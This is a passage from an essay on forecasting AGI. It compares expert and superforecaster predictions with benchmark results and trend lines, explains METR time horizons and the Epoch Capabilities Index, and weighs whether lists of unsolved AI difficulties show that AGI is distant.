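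LEAP's experts, who are more senior and expect AGI much later, did worse on benchmarks. In late 2025 they forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. When the survey opened, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The 2030 forecast was five years too slow, but GPT-5.2 reached it by solving just two problems that no model had solved before.

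FrontierMath is a larger test and gives a clearer result. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was already about 40% by the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers were more optimistic than the panel and more accurate on this question. Several months before Todd made his forecast, they had forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

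### Todd's comparison and the mathematics nobody expected

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with eighteen months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. He thought that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

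The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' 2024 survey asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054, roughly thirty years away. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, 21 months later, in September 2026. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

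Todd gave the breakthrough a 7% chance by December 2027. He had thought answering hard questions with known answers, as FrontierMath requires, might be much easier for AI than finding something new. Many mathematicians would have agreed with him, and this is one reason a record of forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to other forecasts.

Todd graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's, and he chose which questions to include. Most of the questions concern benchmarks and revenue, where AI has done well, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Someone who picked questions about household robots or office jobs could probably have written an article with the opposite headline. But Todd does report that, of his five formal forecasts, three fell within the ranges he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

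He also explains why he underestimated progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so he often forecast halfway between the two, but AI stayed on the faster trend. He had also treated percentage points as equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big an advance as one from 10% to 20%.

### Predictions that came too soon

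In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The grade depends on how one reads Hinton's prediction, since he spoke of how well deep learning would perform and the Ledger counted jobs. His advice about training was still bad, because the country remains short of radiologists.

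Self-driving cars have a similar history. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area, and took years to expand to other cities.

The AI Forecast Ledger was following eleven predictions as of September 2026. Five had come due, and four of those had failed: Hinton's, Musk's date for AI smarter than any human, Sam Altman's suggestion that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Seven months after Amodei's forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it still wasn't true, even on the most charitable reading, that he meant his own company.

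The Ledger's four misses in five are less damning than they sound because it records "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme. Its one success is also less clear than the grade suggests. The Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting the Olympiad gold medal, based on a bet with Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had only put the chance at 16% or more, against Christiano's 8%, so he was closer to right but hadn't said it would happen.

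Some careful forecasters have also expected faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had thought there were fairly compelling arguments that AI might complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that this had not happened and that there had been no very large jumps in progress that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

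Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, including Todd, were right. But this is little evidence about when AGI will arrive, because someone who expected AGI in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2070 could both have predicted a normal economy in 2026.

### How METR and Epoch AI measure progress

Benchmarks are poorly suited to long trend lines, because once AI reaches the top score on one, researchers have to write another. METR and Epoch AI have each built a scale meant to outlast any single test.

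METR's scale is the time a human expert needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed. It runs an AI on every task six times, then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. One can write the curve as

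P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the chance to 80% instead gives t = h / 4^(1/k). If k is 1, for example, a model that can do four-hour tasks half the time can do one-hour tasks 80% of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes much faster. The AI succeeds at such tasks about half the time on average, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

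The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses models that have taken several of the tests to work out how hard each test is compared with the others, much as an examiner might compare pupils who sat different papers. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of that benchmark's curve, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. A model earns a high index by doing well on hard benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses it for simple forecasts and to look for sudden accelerations. Claude Fable 5.2's 174 beat the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so someone extrapolating the index would have been slightly too cautious.

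### Trend lines beside the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in the 2022 tournament with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The questions somewhat favored the rules, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

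Time horizons allow a similar comparison with more recent expert forecasts. On 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half, LEAP asked its panel how long it would be by the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours. A trend line needs only a starting point and a doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, each for a different period. These are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at a very similar rate.

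| Forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| Line doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.7 hours | August 2027 |
| Line doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |
| Line doubling every 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10.9 hours | November 2026 |
| LEAP experts' median | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters' median | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

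The experts' forecast for 2026 was close to the slowest trend line, and Mythos nearly reached their figure before the survey closed. Their 2030 date for an eight-hour horizon is stranger, because getting there from 1.5 hours would mean doubling about every two years, more than three times as slowly as the average since 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert held exactly this view. As a group, though, they seem to have expected a sharp slowdown soon after 2026, which no trend line drawn through METR's data shows.

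Trend lines have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. It was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under twenty by year-end, but she allowed for faster recent growth. Within weeks METR estimated about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours. She didn't take the twelve-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

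One difficulty with trend lines is choosing where to start them. FrontierMath is an extreme case. Around the end of 2024, the best score was 2% just before OpenAI's o3 model and 24% with it. A year later it was 40.7%. A straight line through the log-odds of these scores, which allows for the unequal steps that Todd describes, gives a forecast for September 2026 of about 54% if it starts from 24%, and about 89% if it starts from 2%. The actual score was 94%, much closer to the second forecast, and the two forecasts differ only in whether the starting score includes o3.

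Energy researchers have compared experts and lines over longer periods. Jing Meng and three co-authors published a study in 2021 of forecasts for six technologies, including solar panels and wind turbines. They gathered the costs and ranges that experts had given in past surveys. They then put themselves in the position of a forecaster in those earlier years, used only the data available at the time, and produced forecasts from two rules. One rule, often called Moore's law, has costs fall by a steady percentage each year. The other is Wright's law,

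cost = A × x^(−b)

where x is the total amount ever produced, A is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast people learn. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, costs fall by about 20% each time.

When Meng and her co-authors compared the forecasts with actual costs in 2019, the rules had come closer than the experts in most cases, but nearly all the forecasts from both had been too pessimistic. The rules could not account for how hard governments would start pushing these technologies, and the experts didn't foresee it either, even though they knew about politics.

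### Correcting a forecaster who is always late

If a group's forecasts are always off by the same factor, they are biased but still distinguish earlier events from later ones, and anyone who knows the factor can correct the dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo treat their own scenario roughly this way. At 65% of the pace they predicted, the rise to superintelligence that they had set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before accounting for other changes they expect.

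AI researchers don't seem to overestimate waiting times by a consistent factor. On famous mathematics problems, the 2024 respondents expected a wait about 17 times too long. The 2023 survey's respondents put HLMI 24 years away, and dividing that wait by 17 would have predicted HLMI in early 2025, when it did not arrive.

The errors also haven't all been in the same direction. Energy experts were too pessimistic about costs up to 2019, and the tournament's climate specialists were too optimistic about hydrogen after 2022. Among people who forecast AI, the median LEAP expert has underestimated progress in programming, AI Digest's readers were about right on FrontierMath, and the leaders of AI companies have overestimated the pace of progress.

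A more direct test of discrimination is whether milestones arrive in the order experts expected. In 2016 AI Impacts' 352 respondents gave dates for 32 milestones. Seven years later the blogger Scott Alexander scored them in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged that overall the experts had got the pace "just right". But an average can be right even when some milestones arrive much too early and others much too late. AI had learnt to write school essays but had not yet mastered folding laundry or the video game Angry Birds. The respondents had expected the reverse, with median forecasts of about three years for Angry Birds, six for laundry and ten for essays.

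An AGI date is a forecast for a single milestone, so knowing that researchers are right on average over 32 milestones helps little if nobody can say whether AGI will turn out to be more like the essay or the laundry.

### Choosing the level that counts as AGI

A forecaster can use a trend line to project when the time horizon will reach a month or when the Epoch index will reach 200. To turn that projection into an AGI date, someone has to decide which level counts as AGI, and no data determine which level that is.

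The choice of time-horizon length matters less than one might expect. Here are the dates for three possible thresholds, starting from Mythos's 3.1 hours at 80% success in May 2026 and assuming a 2,000-hour working year.

| Doubling time | A working month | A working year | A forty-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 131 days | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 89 days | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

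A career is 480 times as long as a month, but using a career as the threshold instead delays the date by only two to five years, because a 480-fold increase is about nine doublings. Every date in the table is well before 2050, the date LEAP's experts gave for AGI. The experts either expect the trend to break or don't think that completing long software tasks would amount to AGI, and the second view is easy to defend.

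METR gives three reasons why an AI with an eight-hour time horizon could not automate all jobs. First, the people whose work was timed were as new to the project as a new hire, so an experienced employee would do the same tasks faster. Second, the tasks cover only a few technical fields. Third, the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that a program cannot score. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

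Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range after early 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of under four minutes. Trends fitted to the years since then include that easier period, so the two faster lines in the table may be too fast.

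Long tasks are also hard to measure. In January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's measurements on a new set with much longer tasks, including some that call for judgement. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

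Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these measurements greatly overstate the horizon on real work. He estimated from the Epoch index that the best 80% horizon on METR's tasks would have been about 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares this estimate with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the horizon on real work at around 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively.

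A factor of 133 is about seven doublings. If the horizon on real work also doubled every 131 days, it would reach 26.7 hours in about two and a half years, which would be a short delay to AGI. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But four months is a short time to measure a trend, and critics have replied that some of the work may have been impossible. If no one can do more than a fifth of the tasks at some length, no AI can reach an 80% success rate on them.

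Epoch AI found the same gap between scores on its own index and performance at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's everyday work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores. A score of 174 is therefore too low to count as AGI by that test, but nobody knows whether 190 would be enough.

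Cotra argues that the right threshold could be quite low. Most projects consist of many smaller tasks that a manager can hand out to different people. An AI that could reliably do two weeks of work might therefore keep a project of any size moving, with some copies acting as managers and others doing the work. She doubts this would fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it, but it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

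Two forecasters can agree on every trend line and still disagree about AGI by decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was around 2031 when Erdil was publicly arguing that it was several decades away. A crucial difference was how strongly each took high benchmark scores as evidence that AGI was near.

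## Whether a list of unsolved difficulties shows that AGI is far off

People who doubt that rising scores bring AGI close usually name something the scores leave out, such as common sense, learning on the job or a feel for the physical world. Their argument has a simple form:

1. AGI needs abilities X, Y and Z.
2. Nobody knows how to build them.
3. So AGI is far off.

### Two missing premises

Statements 1 and 2 could both be true a year before AGI arrives. The conclusion also requires that at least one of the listed abilities will take a long time to build, and that nothing could count as AGI without that ability.

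It is harder to argue from a list of difficulties that AGI is near than that it is far off. AGI is far off if even one item is both necessary and slow to solve, but it is near only if every item can be solved quickly and the list is complete. The person who told Sotala that AI's two gaps, in memory and learning, would soon close was also assuming that there were no others.

People who argue from unsolved difficulties to a distant date for AGI often leave out a premise about how long the difficulties will take to solve. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. One reason given was that AI can't learn from video as language models learn from text, despite years of research. But Bouchard concedes in a footnote that "we have no idea when it will be solved". Someone with no idea when a problem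 will be solved can't use it to rule out AGI in the next seven years, so Bouchard's other reasons have to support nearly all of that confidence.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. A difficulty would have to last about fourteen more years to block AGI until then. The panel's median dates imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so a typical expert presumably thinks some difficulty will last that long.

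### Three reasons experts gave in 2017

When Yudkowsky wrote his fire alarm essay, he had been reading articles in which heads of AI laboratories explained why they thought AGI was decades away. They commonly gave three reasons. They didn't know how to build AGI with existing technology. They found it very hard to get even existing systems to work, which they thought the public didn't appreciate. They also used AI every day and saw how stupid it still was.

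Experts may think AGI is far off because they can't see how to build it, their work is difficult and current AI doesn't amaze them. Yudkowsky thought all three reasons would sound true until very late. Wilbur Wright could have given the first in 1901, two years before he and his brother flew a powered airplane. The work feels difficult every year because companies pay researchers to work on whatever is still difficult, and researchers stop being impressed by abilities once they know how to engineer them. On this view, experts would accept that AGI was near only when none of the three reasons held, and by then AGI would probably exist.

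He also answered the complaint about hard work by arguing that future researchers will have better tools. He asked people on Twitter how many years it takes for anything the whole field can barely do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week. The most common answer was five. So he argued that if researchers can do something at all, they are probably at most a few years from doing it easily.

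That has been about right for language models. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and in July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same size and quality in 24 hours for $672.

Yudkowsky's rule has been badly wrong for towel folding. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, picked up and folded 50 towels out of 50, taking about 25 minutes each. By the rule, the task should have been easy by about 2015, but in December 2026 *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots had yet faced. Driving took even longer. A neural network at Carnegie Mellon University could steer a van along a road in 1989, three decades before Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public.

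Yudkowsky was writing about machine learning, and the Berkeley robot relied mostly on hand-written geometry, so he could fairly call it an exception. Robots also need hardware and practice data that researchers can't download. But his reply has a more serious limit, because it concerns things people have already done once, and an obstacle list consists of things nobody has done. Better tools presumably help with those too, but the Twitter answers don't show how quickly they would get done.

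### The least impressive thing AI surely can't do

Yudkowsky attended a conference panel where most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others stayed quiet. During the question period, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

Nobody answered at first. Eventually two people did, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One named a robot that puts away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other named Winograd schemas.

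A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed these puzzles as a test of common sense that would be easier to mark than a conversation and harder to cheat on. The panelist said that recent scores were between 50 and 60%, where guessing gives 50%, and that no technique would reach 80 or 90% in two years.

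By October 2017, with about a year left on the forecast, Yudkowsky knew of a paper that reported scores of up to 70%, and he guessed that the panelist was getting nervous. But the forecast proved right, with perhaps a year to spare. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that no system beat chance on the 285 sentences of the standard set until 2018, when one scored 57.1%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) give the best scores on nearly the same set as 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

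Loading and emptying a dishwasher remained an unsolved difficulty for much longer. In January 2026 the robotics company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot doing both by itself. In July, Jin (2026) reported in *Робот Unitree G1 научился убирать вещи, загружать посудомойку и выполнять другие дела* ("The Unitree G1 robot has learnt to put things away, load a dishwasher and do other chores") on a second robot that could at least do the loading. Videos like Figure's show that a robot can do the job, but not how reliably it would do it over a year.

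Customers' homes are a harder test because they are cluttered and unpredictable, conditions in which earlier automation struggled (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*). In San Francisco, Tau Robotics now charges $30 an hour for a humanoid that vacuums, cleans kitchen counters and takes out the rubbish. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reports that the pilot is open to 1,000 households, each robot costs $50,000 to make, and experts expect wider adoption to take years. So the dishwasher prediction was safe for two years and would have been safe for about eight.

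Both people who answered were therefore right, but Yudkowsky cared more about the silence. He argued that anyone who knows what AI won't do in ten years should have plenty of weaker claims about the next two years ready, and that the panelists had never tried to work out what the field could and couldn't do.

That may have been true of them, but his question is harder than it looks, because answering it requires finding the *least* impressive impossible thing. A doctor can be sure that a patient won't run a marathon next month without knowing the shortest distance the patient can't run. The panelists also had a practical reason to hesitate, since Demis Hassabis was in the room and Yudkowsky thought they all knew that DeepMind might do whatever they named.

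### Four lists and what happened to them

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the first famous list of unsolved difficulties in the 1965 RAND paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people rely on abilities that the programs of his day lacked, such as picking out what matters in a situation and using context to cope with ambiguity. He also made fun of chess programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. Two years later an MIT program beat Dreyfus himself, and he pointed out that he had only described the programs that existed in 1965. A study of famous AI predictions, co-written by Sotala, found Dreyfus impressively accurate about the difficulties ahead. If Winograd schemas are a reasonable test of coping with ambiguity, programs took 54 years to overcome that difficulty.

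Yann LeCun's list has four main items: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. These are too broad to score, but on a podcast in January 2022 he gave a specific example. If someone pushes a table, an object on the table moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, so a language model would never learn it, however powerful it became. By early 2023 OpenAI's chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. They also handled plenty of similar questions that he hadn't discussed, which weakens the objection that they had learned the answer from his own remarks.

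The main item on Dwarkesh Patel's June 2025 list is continual learning, meaning an AI's ability to improve at a job through practice and feedback, as an employee does over six months. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. AI models did lack this ability in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false an earlier forecast that the models of that year would be "constantly learning and updating weights". Continual learning was still on Patel's list in November 2026, but by then he expected superintelligence by 2030.

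Bouchard's list of November 2025 has fared worst. Bouchard asked why language models, after billions of prompts a day, had not produced one new and correct idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field, and doubted that they would even with a million times more data and computing power. The claim that they had produced none was arguably already out of date, because in May 2025 Google DeepMind had announced that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs, had found a way to multiply certain small matrices in 48 steps instead of 49. Ten months after Bouchard's post, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

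| Missing ability | Named by | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess well | Dreyfus, 1965 | Fell in stages: an MIT program beat Dreyfus in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Using context to resolve ambiguity | Dreyfus, 1965 | Fell in 2019, if Winograd schemas are a fair test |
| Learning from text that objects move with the table | LeCun, 2022 | Fell by early 2023 |
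| Lasting memory | LeCun, 2024 | Still a gap |
| Learning on the job as people do | Patel, 2025 | Still a gap |
| Having a new and correct idea | Bouchard, 2025 | Fell by 2026 |
| Learning from video as well as from text | Bouchard, 2025 | Hard to score, since Bouchard gave no test |

Another item on Bouchard's list is a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that increasing the trial-and-error training of language models by as much again as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This may be true without being an obstacle, because AI has solved famous problems without using that much electricity.

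Bouchard's central claim is that AI learns too slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar practised the game StarCraft II for the equivalent of 60,000 years, whereas a professional player needs at most about 23, assuming 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. By that measure, people learn more than 2,500 times faster. But this comparison counts only the program's training, and current models can also learn while they work. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reports that Anthropic's Fable finished the game Pokémon FireRed in June after about 50 hours of play, which she thinks isn't far from what a ten-year-old would need. After adjusting for the much greater computation a child's brain performs, she judges the model significantly more efficient at learning the game. Her comparison leaves out the computation used to train Fable, and the internet is full of Pokémon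 guides, so the result probably weakens Bouchard's claim without refuting it.

The existence of a list of unsolved difficulties doesn't help to tell a near date from a distant one, because anyone can write such a list until the day AGI arrives by listing whatever AI can't yet do. Sceptics have always had one, in 1965, in 2017 and today. People who expect AGI at very different dates can also agree on many of the items. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026), which draws on January interviews with Hassabis, Amodei, Altman, LeCun and others, gives the missing abilities as continual learning, long-term planning, models of the world and robustness. Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, while LeCun said in 2024 that his own route to human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more.

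The lists have changed, though. Holding a conversation and passing a school science test would have been on any list in 1965 and on most in 2017, but nobody would include either today. That is some evidence that AGI is closer than it was, but it doesn't show how many difficulties people have yet to think of.

### Why a solved problem is hard to interpret

In the 1950s a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In a conversation with the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published by Stanford HAI, one speaker recalls that people reacted by thinking human-level intelligence must be just around the corner. It wasn't, because proving those theorems took much less intelligence than people had assumed.

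Chess is the best-known case. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second on chips built for chess and evaluated them with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It could not have played draughts. People who had thought that world-class chess required general intelligence could conclude from its win either that machines had become much more general or that chess had never required general intelligence, and the second conclusion was almost entirely right.

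Yudkowsky pointed out that the first impressive tasks machines complete will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, because people are unsure how much thought each task takes and how much of it a machine can avoid with shortcuts.

A small model makes the problem clearer. Suppose a listed item can fall in either of two ways over some period, through a narrow trick, with probability s, or through general progress, with probability g. If the two are independent, then

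P(the item falls) = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − g)

Let g be 50% if AGI is near and 5% if it is far. These numbers are again only illustrative.

| | Trick unlikely (s = 5%) | Trick likely (s = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the item falls if AGI is near | 52.5% | 80% |
| Chance the item falls if AGI is far | 9.75% | 62% |
| Likelihood ratio if it falls | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Likelihood ratio if it survives | 0.53 | 0.53 |

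When a trick is likely to solve a problem, its solution is almost no evidence that AGI is near. But if the problem remains unsolved, that is equally strong evidence whether a trick was likely or not, because the factor (1 − s) appears in the probability of this outcome both if AGI is near and if it is far, and so cancels. This gives sceptics some support, since a problem that neither tricks nor general progress has solved counts against a near date, even if its solution would have meant little.

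How strongly an unsolved difficulty suggests that AGI is far off depends on how likely it is that the difficulty would already have been solved if AGI were near. People tend to list the abilities they expect AI to acquire last, which are the ones most likely to be missing shortly before AGI. The fact that AI still lacks them is therefore little evidence that AGI is far off.

Winograd schemas show how a careful test can fail. Several of their champions, including Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, later wrote a paper with Vid Kocijan about the test's defeat. They admit they had assumed that because people seem to use common sense to solve the schemas, a machine would need it too. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The computer scientist Ed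 Hovy had guessed that a smart graduate student with the right resources could beat the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

Other researchers made a harder version of the test. They collected about 44,000 new problems and removed those that a language model could answer from superficial patterns, but a system soon scored 91.2% on the remaining problems. Kocijan and colleagues think this score reflects little progress in common sense. They conclude that a test that is easy to mark is often a poor test of the ability people care about.

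I think they understate the importance of what happened in 2019. The systems that beat Winograd schemas first learned from huge amounts of ordinary text, and the same approach led to ChatGPT and the models of 2026. The scores didn't prove that those systems had common sense, but the method that produced them turned out to be very general. The way a difficulty is solved is often more informative than the fact that it was solved. Yudkowsky looked at AlphaGo this way in 2017, and thought that DeepMind had applied relatively general techniques to a single game. Within two years of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, DeepMind had a program that taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm.

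### Items worth naming in advance

The best list of obstacles in the history of nuclear energy had one item, the need for Landau's reaction, in which neutrons release further neutrons. Physicists could test for this reaction, and nobody could build a reactor without it.

Lists for AGI rarely do so well, but some come close. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* covers tasks from its author's own work at Epoch. One was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing platform Substack and to Epoch's website. The author tried an AI agent, which managed part of the article but did badly on the footnotes. The author gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole task, however slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. The task counts as done only if the author would want to use the result. Moving footnotes isn't central to intelligence, but a company can't run on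 AI that fails at it.

Sceptics can also say when they expect the difficulties they list to be solved. In their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events for at least a decade. Khoja takes up this prediction in *AI and Its Consequences* and gives a 60% chance that AI will outdo trained people by the end of November 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published by Metaculus in December, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. Not all the questions were geopolitical, and the bots only tied, so Khoja may have been slightly early, but a decade now looks much too long.

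Cotra's list is the most thorough. In January 2026 she named ten tasks in five areas. In each area she gave one task an 80% chance of being solved by the end of the year and a harder one a 20% chance. Here is how she scored them in August.

| Area | Task given 80% | Task given 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
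| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of roughly festival standard: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make a game as good as an admired one: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

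Cotra's probabilities imply that about five of the ten milestones should be reached by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5). By mid-August about four had been, if the doubtful paper counts, and she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but she had not heard of AI planning a wedding from start to finish, and she was sure she would have, given how much people would pay for it. She expects that poor reliability and judgement would ruin a project of that size.

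She didn't infer directly from the results that more extreme milestones would come earlier, such as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its technical staff than its AI agents. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Her caution is sensible, but her otherwise excellent list has a gap, because she hadn't decided in January how much a given score would change her forecast. People who decide this afterwards can easily explain away results they don't like.

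*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks et al., October 2025) keeps the list fixed so that models can be compared over time. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and gives each a tenth of the total score.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
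|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

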